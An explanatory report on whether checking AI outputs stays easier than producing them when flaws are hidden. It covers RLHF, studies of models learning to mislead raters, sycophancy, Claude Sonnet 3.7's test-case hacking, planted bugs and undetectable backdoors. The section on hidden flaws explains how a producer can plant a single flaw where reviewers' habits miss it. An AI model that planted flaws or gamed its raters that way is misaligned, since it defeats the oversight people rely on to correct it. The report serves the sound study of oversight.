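# Whether checking AI outputs stays easier than producing them when flaws are hidden on purpose

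## How AI training depends on people who check outputs

Companies train AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants partly on human judgment. People say which of a system's outputs are better, and training makes outputs like those more common. People also check outputs once a system is in use, as when an engineer reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. Here, *checking* means deciding whether an output is good enough to accept, and *producing* means making a good output. Researchers also call these tasks verification (or evaluation) and generation.

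All of this assumes that the person checking can tell a good output from a bad one. This is a much stronger assumption for a large program or a long technical argument than for a two-line answer to a simple question.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the AI model under training the *policy*, and this report calls the people who judge its outputs *raters*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and textbooks still teach the method from it. It runs roughly like this:

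1. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that mostly just continued whatever text it received, so contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate.
2. Raters compare the answers. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for some 33,000 prompts. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
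3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The policy trains against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read these answers, which is the point of having a reward model: the policy needs far more judgments than raters could supply.

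The mathematics is short. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B comes out as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the rater should be equally likely to pick either one, and if A leads by two points, the rater should pick A about 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the policy to maximize its average score minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, and it may give high scores to nonsense that is unlike that text.

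Neither the formula nor the penalty has a term for whether an answer is correct, so correctness affects training only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. That effect can be substantial. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% of the time against 41%). But raters' judgments are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of raters they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

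RLHF is now one part of the training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic test decides whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics. Developers also use AI models in place of some of the human raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be exploitable. These variants change who or what does the checking, but the policy still raises its score by passing a check.

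### A program that passes the quick test

Suppose a user asks for a program that decides whether a given year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The policy writes two programs. Program A only tests whether the year is divisible by 4. Program B implements the full rule and is a little longer.

A rater with a few minutes tests the years 2023 and 2024, then 2000 as an extra check. Both programs get all three right. Program A is shorter and easier to read, so the rater prefers it. The reward model then learns to score programs like A higher, and the policy writes more of them.

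Program A is wrong for three years in every 400. A rater who picked years at random would need about 92 tries for an even chance of hitting one of them, while a rater who remembered the century rule would need one. This rater did neither, and both programs gave the same test results, so the rater chose the tidier one. This did not require any intent to deceive on the policy's part. Training rewarded what looked good to the rater, which differed from what was good in the years the rater did not check.

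Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with human raters. In a pilot study, people judging a program wrote an average of only 2.4 tests for it, and these were simple tests without large numbers or long strings. The researchers therefore trained a small coding model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

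The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the AI's programs after training, though the share of correct programs had barely risen. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, including tests not used in training. The later programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read and pushed the students to rely on tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, against 540), so a drop in effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes.

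Two tests out of 34 make a poor reward, and a developer who had the full set would use it. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness, it misled people far less often. But developers rely on human judgment mostly where no full set of tests exists, and the two-test reward tracked the students' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts tracked each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Training had a similar effect on questions about long passages, where the reward model had learned from public votes on chatbot answers. Raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before this training and 70.2% after it. The models were small and are now old, and the raters were in a hurry, so the direction of these results probably carries over to current systems better than their size does.

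RLHF can also fail in a way that is easy to confuse with this one, when the reward model gives a high score to something no rater would like, such as a string of rare words that happens to trigger it. According to Lambert, the score usually keeps climbing during training while real quality peaks and then declines, and some of this is unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned stand-in for what people want. A person who reads the strange output will usually reject it, so developers can collect new comparisons on the newest outputs and retrain the reward model. This helps much less with the leap-year program, because the same rater, shown program A again, approves it again. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this as a standard problem of RLHF, in which a wrong answer may get a high rating merely because it looks convincing.

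### Why raters now get help from AI models

The obvious remedy is for raters to check more carefully, and there are limits to how far that can go.

Some outputs are hard to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review AI-written code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but they still missed many of the bugs, sometimes because they did not know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to reliably assess the best models' outputs.

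The amount of output that people have to check is also growing. *When AI builds itself* gives internal figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate real productivity, but a reviewer still has to read them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

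Public projects already show some of the strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied the open-source code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. For changes without detectable AI use, the share that received a formal review from another person stayed at about 80%. But reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. The number fell to 46% of its earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes with AI use. (These figures leave out accounts that submit changes in bulk, which get much less human review.) People were still reviewing most of the work, but apparently less closely. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code would also draw fewer of them. Bodkin and colleagues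 think sheer volume risks overwhelming human oversight long before AI outputs exceed what an expert could understand.

Developers have responded by giving the checkers AI help. One form is a *critic*, a model that reads an output and points out specific faults. For the leap-year program, a useful critic would write that the program calls 1900 a leap year. The rater could confirm that in a few seconds without having thought to check 1900 themselves. Similar automated reviewers now read proposed code changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewers cover every change to internal code.

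Critics are one of several kinds of method known as *scalable oversight*. The term dates from 2016 and at first meant making good use of limited human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and most later work quotes that definition. The emphasis moved from the quantity of supervision to its difficulty. In this report, scalable oversight means methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Bowman and colleagues want such methods to keep working even when a model knows important things its supervisors don't, or is deliberately trying to mislead them. In both cases, the rater has to get reliable information from sources that may be unreliable, possibly including the assistant.

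### The question

Most of these methods rest on the hope that checking is easier than producing, which Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called a common theme of the field. If this holds, a rater does not need to be as capable as the policy. A person who could not have written a program might still be able to tell whether it works, and a good critic could help them judge harder programs than they could alone. Assisted raters could then supervise a policy stronger than themselves. The critic's job would also be easier than the policy's, because the critic is checking too.

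A *hidden flaw*, a serious fault that the rater's usual checks tend to miss, puts this in doubt. Someone can hide a flaw on purpose, as when McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working code to train and test a critic. A flaw can also be hidden because training favoured outputs that pass the rater's checks, as with the leap-year program. In both cases, the output looks fine to the rater.

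AI help doesn't obviously remove the problem. If a rater approves whatever an AI critic doesn't flag, then training on the rater's approval rewards the policy for any output the critic doesn't flag, even if it has faults. Trębacz mentions a version of this risk at OpenAI, where the same model writes and reviews code, so the code might pass review by default. The raters in the experiments of Wen and colleagues had no AI critic, so those results don't show how assisted raters would have done.

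A policy is *optimized against a check* when its training rewards it for passing that check. People's experience of checking others' work comes mostly from situations where no one has optimized against the check, and mistakes fall more or less at random. The question here is whether checking remains easier than producing when the policy has been optimized against the check raters are using, assuming that checking is usually easier and that raters have the best AI help available.

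## The claim that checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike made the best-known case for this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI. He proposed building an AI system that does alignment research and having people check its results. The plan saves effort only if checking the research is easier for people than doing it. Leike thinks it is, because he thinks checking is easier than producing in most areas of life. He gives evidence from games, consumer products, jobs, academic review and mathematics.

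### Leike's evidence

Spectators who can't play as well as the players can still tell who is winning a football match from the scoreboard, and get a rough idea of who is ahead in chess by counting pieces. Leike remarks that any game worth watching has this property. That makes games weak evidence about other tasks, since a game that spectators can't follow doesn't become a popular sport.

Something similar holds for products. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building one, even for fuzzy qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Leike's counterexample is nutritional supplements. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in a pill, and low-quality supplements often flood the market. Even with ordinary products, buyers mostly check what is easy to check. An office chair can feel comfortable in the shop but hold your neck at a bad angle, and if your neck becomes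 sore weeks later, it may take some work to trace the soreness to the chair.

Leike points out that companies put far less effort into evaluating employees than the employees put into their work. If those evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped evaluations should do better than those that didn't. This seems right, but a manager has months of results to go on, so it doesn't follow that the manager could find one serious mistake in a particular piece of work.

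Leike gives numbers for one example, academic review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend about three hours each judging it, or 12 hours in total. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, Leike puts agreement on acceptance at 94%.

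NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The actual rate was 77%, so the reviewers were picking up something real, but less than the raw figure suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both could overlook the same kind of error. Leike draws the fairly modest conclusion that checking is easier at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

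He also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard for someone who sees only the encrypted data to tell that the picture was of a dog.

Leike warns, however, that inputs built by an adversary may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. For example, superhuman Go programs have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, and a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training. He also leaves open how much easier checking is when the checker can't experiment, as when a program may contain malicious code and so isn't safe to run. In that case, he says, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw, which would be an exception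 to the principle that checking is easier than producing.

### P, NP and a dinner party

Leike's mathematical evidence is the widespread belief among computer scientists that P and NP are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains P roughly as the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP as the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k as the problem size n grows. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether NP contains any others was still an open question in early December 2026.

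A smaller puzzle shows the structure better. Suppose you are planning a dinner and may invite Ana, Ben and Cleo, subject to these rules:

1. At least one of the three comes.
2. If Ana comes, Ben comes.
3. If Ben comes, Cleo comes.
4. Ana and Cleo don't both come.
5. If Cleo comes, so does Ana or Ben.

There are eight possible guest lists, counting the empty one, and going through them shows that only "Ben and Cleo" works. If someone hands you that list, you only need to check it against each rule. The list is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that settles a question once you see it.

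This is a case of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The version in which no rule mentions more than three guests is called 3-SAT. With 100 guests there are about 10^30 possible lists, but checking one list still takes a single pass through the rules. Practical solvers don't try every list, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains.

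If we add a sixth rule, that Ben and Cleo don't both come, no guest list works, so there is no list to show you as proof. You could check this by finding a broken rule in each of the eight possible lists, but here there is also a shorter argument. Rules 3 and 6 exclude Ben, so rule 2 excludes Ana, so rule 1 requires Cleo, and rule 5 forbids Cleo from coming alone. But no known kind of proof always stays short for large puzzles, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

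### Showing a flaw and ruling one out

The claim that a program contains a flaw has a short witness, an input on which the program fails, so it is like the claim that some guest list works. For the leap-year program, the witness is the year 1900. Saying that the program contains no flaw is like saying that no guest list works, because it is a claim about every place a flaw could be. A rater who tests 2023, 2024 and 2000 has ruled out three of those places.

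It is usually easy to confirm a security hole that somebody has already reported, which is a good reason to want AI critics. But accepting a program means believing that no serious hole remains, and people often confuse these two judgments. Suppose a critic reports a flaw, a rater confirms it, the policy fixes it, and the process repeats. Even if every round goes well, the rater still doesn't know when to stop. If the critic eventually reports nothing, the program may be fine, or the critic may have missed something.

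I think this makes P ≠ NP much weaker support for the optimistic view than it first appears.

If P ≠ NP, then some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, as Leike says. But then no fast method can recognise every puzzle that has no solution either, because the same method would reveal which puzzles have one. Finding an input of limited length that makes a program fail is a puzzle of this kind, so no fast method can tell in every case whether a program is free of such inputs. The conjecture supports the optimist where the output itself shows that it is correct, as a completed Sudoku does. But because it also makes flaws hard to rule out, it counts, if anything, against the optimist where acceptance depends on the absence of a flaw.

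These are worst-case results, and most programs that people write are far from the worst case. That is less reassuring when the producer is dishonest and can choose which case the checker gets.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

In October 2026, AI systems narrowed the formal gap between solving and checking. Trying every guest list takes 2^n steps for n guests, and a method from 1985 reduces this to roughly 1.62^n. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such exponential growth is unavoidable, and 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a machine-checked version in the proof language Lean. OpenAI independently proved the hypothesis false.

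The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, but the result can still be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent were the square root of n. A puzzle with 10,000 guests would then take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, while trying every list would take 2^10,000. Checking one guest list against 40,000 rules would take about 40,000 short steps. Search would be faster than trying every list, but not necessarily as fast as checking, and Cook notes that no polynomial-time method for 3-SAT is known.

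The refuted hypothesis implied P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP can be true without it. After the refutation, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%. He wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice, because it wouldn't necessarily provide an algorithm fast enough to use, as Basu and Sabin point out.

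Faster search can also help the checker. Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions to a puzzle and returns zero when there are none, so it speeds up ruling out a solution as well as finding one. In principle, the same applies to flaws wherever someone can write "there is an input that breaks this program" as a 3-SAT puzzle. Faster search hurts those who rely on search staying slow, as much of cryptography does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites the refutations as a reason to doubt whether scalable oversight should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also cites follow-up work that uses the refutations to speed up an attack on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects some widely used encryption.

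### Wentworth's halting example

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to using P ≠ NP as evidence that checking is easier than producing. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the ease of checking them is not evidence of how many real tasks are like that. Everyday experience is a similarly biased sample, since people mostly buy and delegate things whose quality they can judge, because the rest are hard to buy or delegate.

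Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program it receives. One program that is hard to check works through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians expect it to run forever, but those axioms can't prove this unless they are themselves contradictory.

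One reply is that this compares two different tasks, since the producer has to write only one program while the checker has to handle every program. If the checker only has to judge the one-line program that the producer wrote, checking is trivial too. This reply works well for an honest producer, but an adversary who knows the checker's method can look for a program that defeats it, so the checker has to be ready for far more programs than it will ever see.

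A better reply is that the checker doesn't have to settle every case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that is 6.0000001 inches. To check it, you would need very precise instruments, and you might also have to define the height of a heap. You could instead ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can reject it without deciding whether it halts.

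The checker can also demand evidence along with the output. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that online encryption depends on it, as Quanta Magazine explains. A checker given only the product would therefore struggle to confirm that it has two large prime factors. But a producer who made the number by multiplying the primes can hand them over, and the checker then only needs to confirm that they are prime and multiply them.

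### What it costs to refuse

Refusing any output you can't verify protects you only if acceptable outputs exist in a form you can check and the producer can supply them. Both conditions hold for sand piles and products of primes, but less obviously for the work people want from advanced AI.

Leike adopts the same rule, that people should mistrust the model and discard anything they can't rigorously evaluate. He imagines a policy that writes code relying on some number being prime, based only on a kind of intuition. An AI assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and people throw the code away. This is the right decision if the policy was trying to sneak in a bug, but if its intuition was correct, they have lost good code and must run something slower or do the task themselves. Leike accepts that this loss could be substantial. He thinks alignment research can tolerate it better than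 a commercial product could, because a system that does research for its own developers doesn't have to compete in a market.

He also discusses a scenario in which an AI system predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions, and uses them to design a drug. People can run trials, but the trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. Rejecting the drug and asking for a different one doesn't help, because the next one has the same gap in the evidence. People then have to choose between going without the drug and taking the risk.

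Asking the producer again also gives flawed outputs more chances to be accepted. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of flawed outputs, and a producer that can only make flawed ones submits 20. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Training involves far more than 20 attempts, and it rewards the ones the checker accepts.

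The checker also has to notice when it can't verify something. The program that looks for contradictions is easy to refuse because it is obviously strange, but a program with a subtle trick might look as though it plainly halts. Optimists expect that someone could point out the trick and that the checker would then see it. They ask for an example of a flaw that stays hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Experiments partly avoid this problem by inserting flaws whose location the researchers know, as McAleese and colleagues did.

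### Whether it holds for alignment research

Leike claims that his examples strongly suggest, but don't prove, that alignment research is easier to check than to produce. He also warns sceptics that if it were no easier to check, human researchers would be in trouble too, because a person who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

But when people judge human research, they rely on the author's honesty as well as on reading the work, usually without thinking about it. A human proposal may well contain mistakes, but it probably wasn't picked from thousands of drafts because it looked right to reviewers. Training an AI on reviewers' approval does something close to that kind of selection. People may also be too easy to convince, since informal arguments with hidden gaps persuade experts fairly often.

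A more abstract argument for pessimism is that proposals that look promising may vastly outnumber those that work. This alone settles little, because a lot depends on how the producer arrives at a proposal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and only 2^100 of those would work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking one that works. More time or better critics would reduce the number that look promising, but they would have to reduce it enormously. Nobody picks proposals at random, though, and the same reasoning would imply that almost all persuasive human research is worthless, however skilled the researchers.

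Whether checking is easier also depends on the kind of research. In the 2023 AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike divided the tasks he wanted to automate into two groups. One was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other included questions such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he still maintained that checking is easier than producing for academic research, including alignment research.

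In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work by how hard they are to evaluate. The easiest is work where a number is supposed to go up, because you can look at the number. Empirical alignment research is harder to evaluate, but it resembles other experimental science in that researchers form a hypothesis, derive a prediction and test it. They have some advantages over biologists, since they can run experiments quickly and can inspect and alter every part of a model. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate. It covers arguments that don't yet make testable predictions and that no formal method can check, such as an account of how a future system might become dangerous. People can only evaluate such an argument by thinking about whether it is right, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method.

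He proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest, for example by testing scalable oversight or ways of detecting deception. This order is sensible, but it still requires trusting the empirical work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that automated research will contain undetected systematic errors. Optimisation pressure would concentrate mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and the mistakes may not look like human ones. Systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so one system's approval of another's work would be weaker evidence than a second human opinion. Even if individual results are correct, combining them could produce an overconfident judgment that a system is safe.

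Leike has become more optimistic about alignment overall but is explicit about this difficulty. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He also recalled worrying signs in earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack test cases, or get a program past its tests without properly solving the task. In a post on X, Leike wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it requires research taste. His team therefore gave its automated alignment researcher a problem in scalable oversight, hoping that progress there would make it possible to automate fuzzier work that people can supervise only weakly.

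Even crisp tasks involve a good deal of fuzzy judgment. A model that runs an experiment decides what to plot, which odd results to mention and when to stop looking for errors, and a clear score at the end doesn't check those decisions. The claim that checking is easier seems fairly sound for experiments that other people can repeat, but much weaker for a safety case, the overall argument that a new system is safe to use. Engineers make such arguments for rockets and nuclear plants based on what they know in detail about how those systems fail. For an AI system, the argument has to rule out dangerous behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. One example of such behaviour can refute the argument, but no single example can establish it.

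## What changes when a flaw has been hidden

Suppose an AI system gives you a derivation with 10,000 steps. Writing it yourself would take about an hour per step, or 10,000 hours in total. Reading it takes six minutes per step, or 1,000 hours, so checking takes a tenth as long as producing. Suppose also that the system made one step wrong on purpose and spent an extra hour making that step look right. You would have to read for 950 hours to have a 95% chance of finding it.

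*Planting effort* is the effort a producer spends to hide a flaw in an output. *Search effort* is the effort a checker must spend to find that flaw with a stated probability. In this example, search effort is 950 times planting effort, but checking still takes only a tenth of the effort of producing. Both ratios hold because producing the output takes 10,000 steps of honest work, while planting the flaw means sabotaging only one. An optimist who compares checking with producing and a sceptic who compares it with planting can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether checking is easier.

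Comparing the effort of checking with the effort of producing is useful when you trust the producer and are deciding whether to delegate the derivation. The effort of searching for flaws matters more if the producer may be working against you, because you need that search to be reasonably safe from even one planted flaw.

The work needed to plant a flaw varies a lot. The flawed leap-year program took less work than a correct one, because leaving out the century rule made it shorter. A producer that doesn't know what the checker looks at may have to try many flaws before one gets through. When a flaw comes from training, those tries happen during training and use the developer's compute.

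You could also discard the derivation and write your own, which takes 10,000 hours. This limits how much work a hidden flaw can cause you: if finding it would take longer than that, you can redo the work instead. (Leike's caveat about code that isn't safe to run was an example.) Your own version may contain mistakes, but nobody will have hidden them on purpose. The limit applies only if you can do the work yourself. A rater who supervises a policy stronger than themselves often can't, and then only the rater's patience limits the search. Even a checker who can do the work gains nothing by delegating it if they end up redoing it.

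### Random samples and reviewers' habits

The 950 hours come from simple arithmetic. If one step in 10,000 is wrong and you read 100 steps chosen at random, you have a 1% chance of reading the wrong one. For 95% you need to read 9,500. More flaws make the search much easier:

| Wrong steps in 10,000 | Chance that 100 random steps include one | Steps to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
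| 10 | about 10% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | about 64% | about 300 |

All of this assumes that you recognise a wrong step when you read it. If you do so only 80% of the time, reading the entire derivation once gives you an 80% chance of finding the flaw.

An honest but careless producer who gets 1% of 10,000 steps wrong makes about 100 mistakes, so a sample of 300 steps will probably include at least one. Reviewers can often do better than sampling because they know where mistakes tend to occur. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, students often began by looking for code that might read past the end of a list. This worked well on programs from before the training, which contained such errors fairly often.

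A reviewer's habits are good at catching accidental flaws, but a producer that hides a flaw deliberately can learn these habits and put the flaw where the reviewer is less likely to look. It can't evade a random sample this way, because it doesn't know which steps you will draw. But it does control how many flaws there are, and it will use as few as it needs. Random sampling is weak against a single flaw, since the chance of catching one wrong step in 100 draws is 1% wherever the step is.

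Flaws that training favours need not be rare, because training removes only the flaws that the checks catch. Wen and colleagues compare a pair of programs, one written before training and one after. The later program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the earlier one. A single test drawn at random from the full set would therefore have exposed a fault in the later program about three times in four. But the student evaluators didn't have the full set to draw from, and they wrote the kinds of tests that people usually write.

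### One flaw is enough to reject

The checker also has an advantage, because finding one flaw is enough to reject an output. If each flaw has a probability p of being caught, independently of the others, then k flaws all go undetected with probability (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, a single flaw goes undetected 99% of the time, but 100 flaws all go undetected only about 37% of the time.

This argument is strong when a producer needs many flaws to do damage, but weak when one flaw is enough, because the producer then plants only one.

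The argument is somewhat stronger over many outputs. If the checker has a 1% chance of catching each flaw, a policy that plants one in each of 100 derivations has about a 63% chance of being caught at least once. But on average, 99 flaws get through before the first is caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each flaw does and what people do when they catch one. If each flaw does little damage, and one discovery leads the developer to withdraw the policy and recheck its earlier work, the policy may lose more than it gains by planting flaws. But catching the hundredth flaw does little good if any of the earlier 99 could give an attacker lasting control of a bank's computers.

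People who catch a hidden flaw also have to realise that it was planted. A planted bug can look just like an honest mistake, and people usually fix an honest mistake and carry on.

### How well the evidence on training holds up

Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment bears most directly on whether ordinary training favours hidden flaws. The 35 participants had experience of reading and answering questions. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a model's argument for one of the answers.

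The researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from public votes on chatbot answers, and its results are given earlier. The other had learned from people who judged arguments on this same kind of task, with no time limit and with instructions to do their best. Even with these more careful judgments, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it. The model made up evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might begin by defending answer A and end up defending B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented statistics were more convincing.

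Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had scored 99.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing, when used on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, their method did little better than guessing. A detector that works on planted flaws may therefore miss the ones that arise in training, which is a problem because researchers often test detectors on planted flaws.

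The question-answering results now look much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. They roughly reproduced the original pattern with the original set-up. When they made the set-up more realistic, the model stopped gaining reward without gaining accuracy, and its accuracy rose above 70%, where guessing gives 50%. One of the bugs cut text off before the end. When they kept this truncation but made the other changes, including using a newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the exploitation still disappeared.

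Chandna and colleagues reran only this one setting and say their evidence is not comprehensive, but their result makes it hard to put much weight on the question-answering figures. A model given too little of the passage to find the right answer can learn little except how to sound right. The programming experiment is somewhat stronger evidence if read as a test of what happens when the reward resembles a hasty rater's checks. It doesn't establish that a competent developer using RLHF would get the same result.

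Researchers have more widely confirmed a simpler effect called *sycophancy*, in which models trained on human preferences tend to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews this work, including an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 finding that models went along with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable. These cases support the claim that training favours whatever raters like. They are weaker evidence about hidden flaws, because people noticed the flattery fairly quickly once they were looking at many conversations.

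### Bugs planted in voting software

Electronic voting gave computer scientists an early reason to study deliberate flaws, since an insider who writes the software could try to steal an election. *Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004), a Rice University project also used as a course assignment, found that bugs were easy to introduce into an electronic voting system and difficult to detect in an audit.

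By contrast, Ka-Ping Yee wrote the voting software Pvote to be as secure and as easy to verify as possible. For a security review, Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner then planted a bug in it. Wagner described the set-up in *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) and invited the public to look for the bug too. They added the bug after Yee had designed the code to expose bugs, so the reviewers didn't face a program built from the start to conceal something.

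The people who planted the bug chose one that the standard pre-election test would miss. In that test, officials cast some ballots, usually with at least one vote for each candidate, and check that the machine counts them correctly. Someone who knows the test can plant a bug that stays inactive during it, much as the leap-year program works for every year a typical rater tries.

The reviewers got a lot of help. Yee and Wagner told them that a marked region of 100 lines in one file contained at least one bug, and gave them a detailed written argument for why the original software was secure. They warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, but saved them time, without giving the bug away, by promising truthful answers to any factual question that the reviewers could in principle have settled mechanically, such as how the programming language behaves.

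Usually, nobody tells a rater who reads AI-written code that a flaw exists, let alone which 100 lines it is in. In a 10,000-line program, knowing the right 100 lines would rule out 99% of the places to look.

For his public challenge, Wagner left out part of the written argument because it contained the original code. Anyone who had that code could have compared the two versions automatically and found the bug at once. A checker who has a trusted copy of the same work can therefore find a planted flaw with almost no searching. Such a copy is easy to get when someone has tampered with existing software, but for new work the only way to get one is to redo the work.

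Both projects predate AI reviewers, which can read far more code than people can, so the projects are better evidence of where a planter's advantage comes from than of how large it is today.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Finding a hidden flaw can take far more work than planting it, and cryptography gives an extreme example. A *backdoor* in a trained model is a hidden mechanism that changes the model's behaviour on inputs carrying a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

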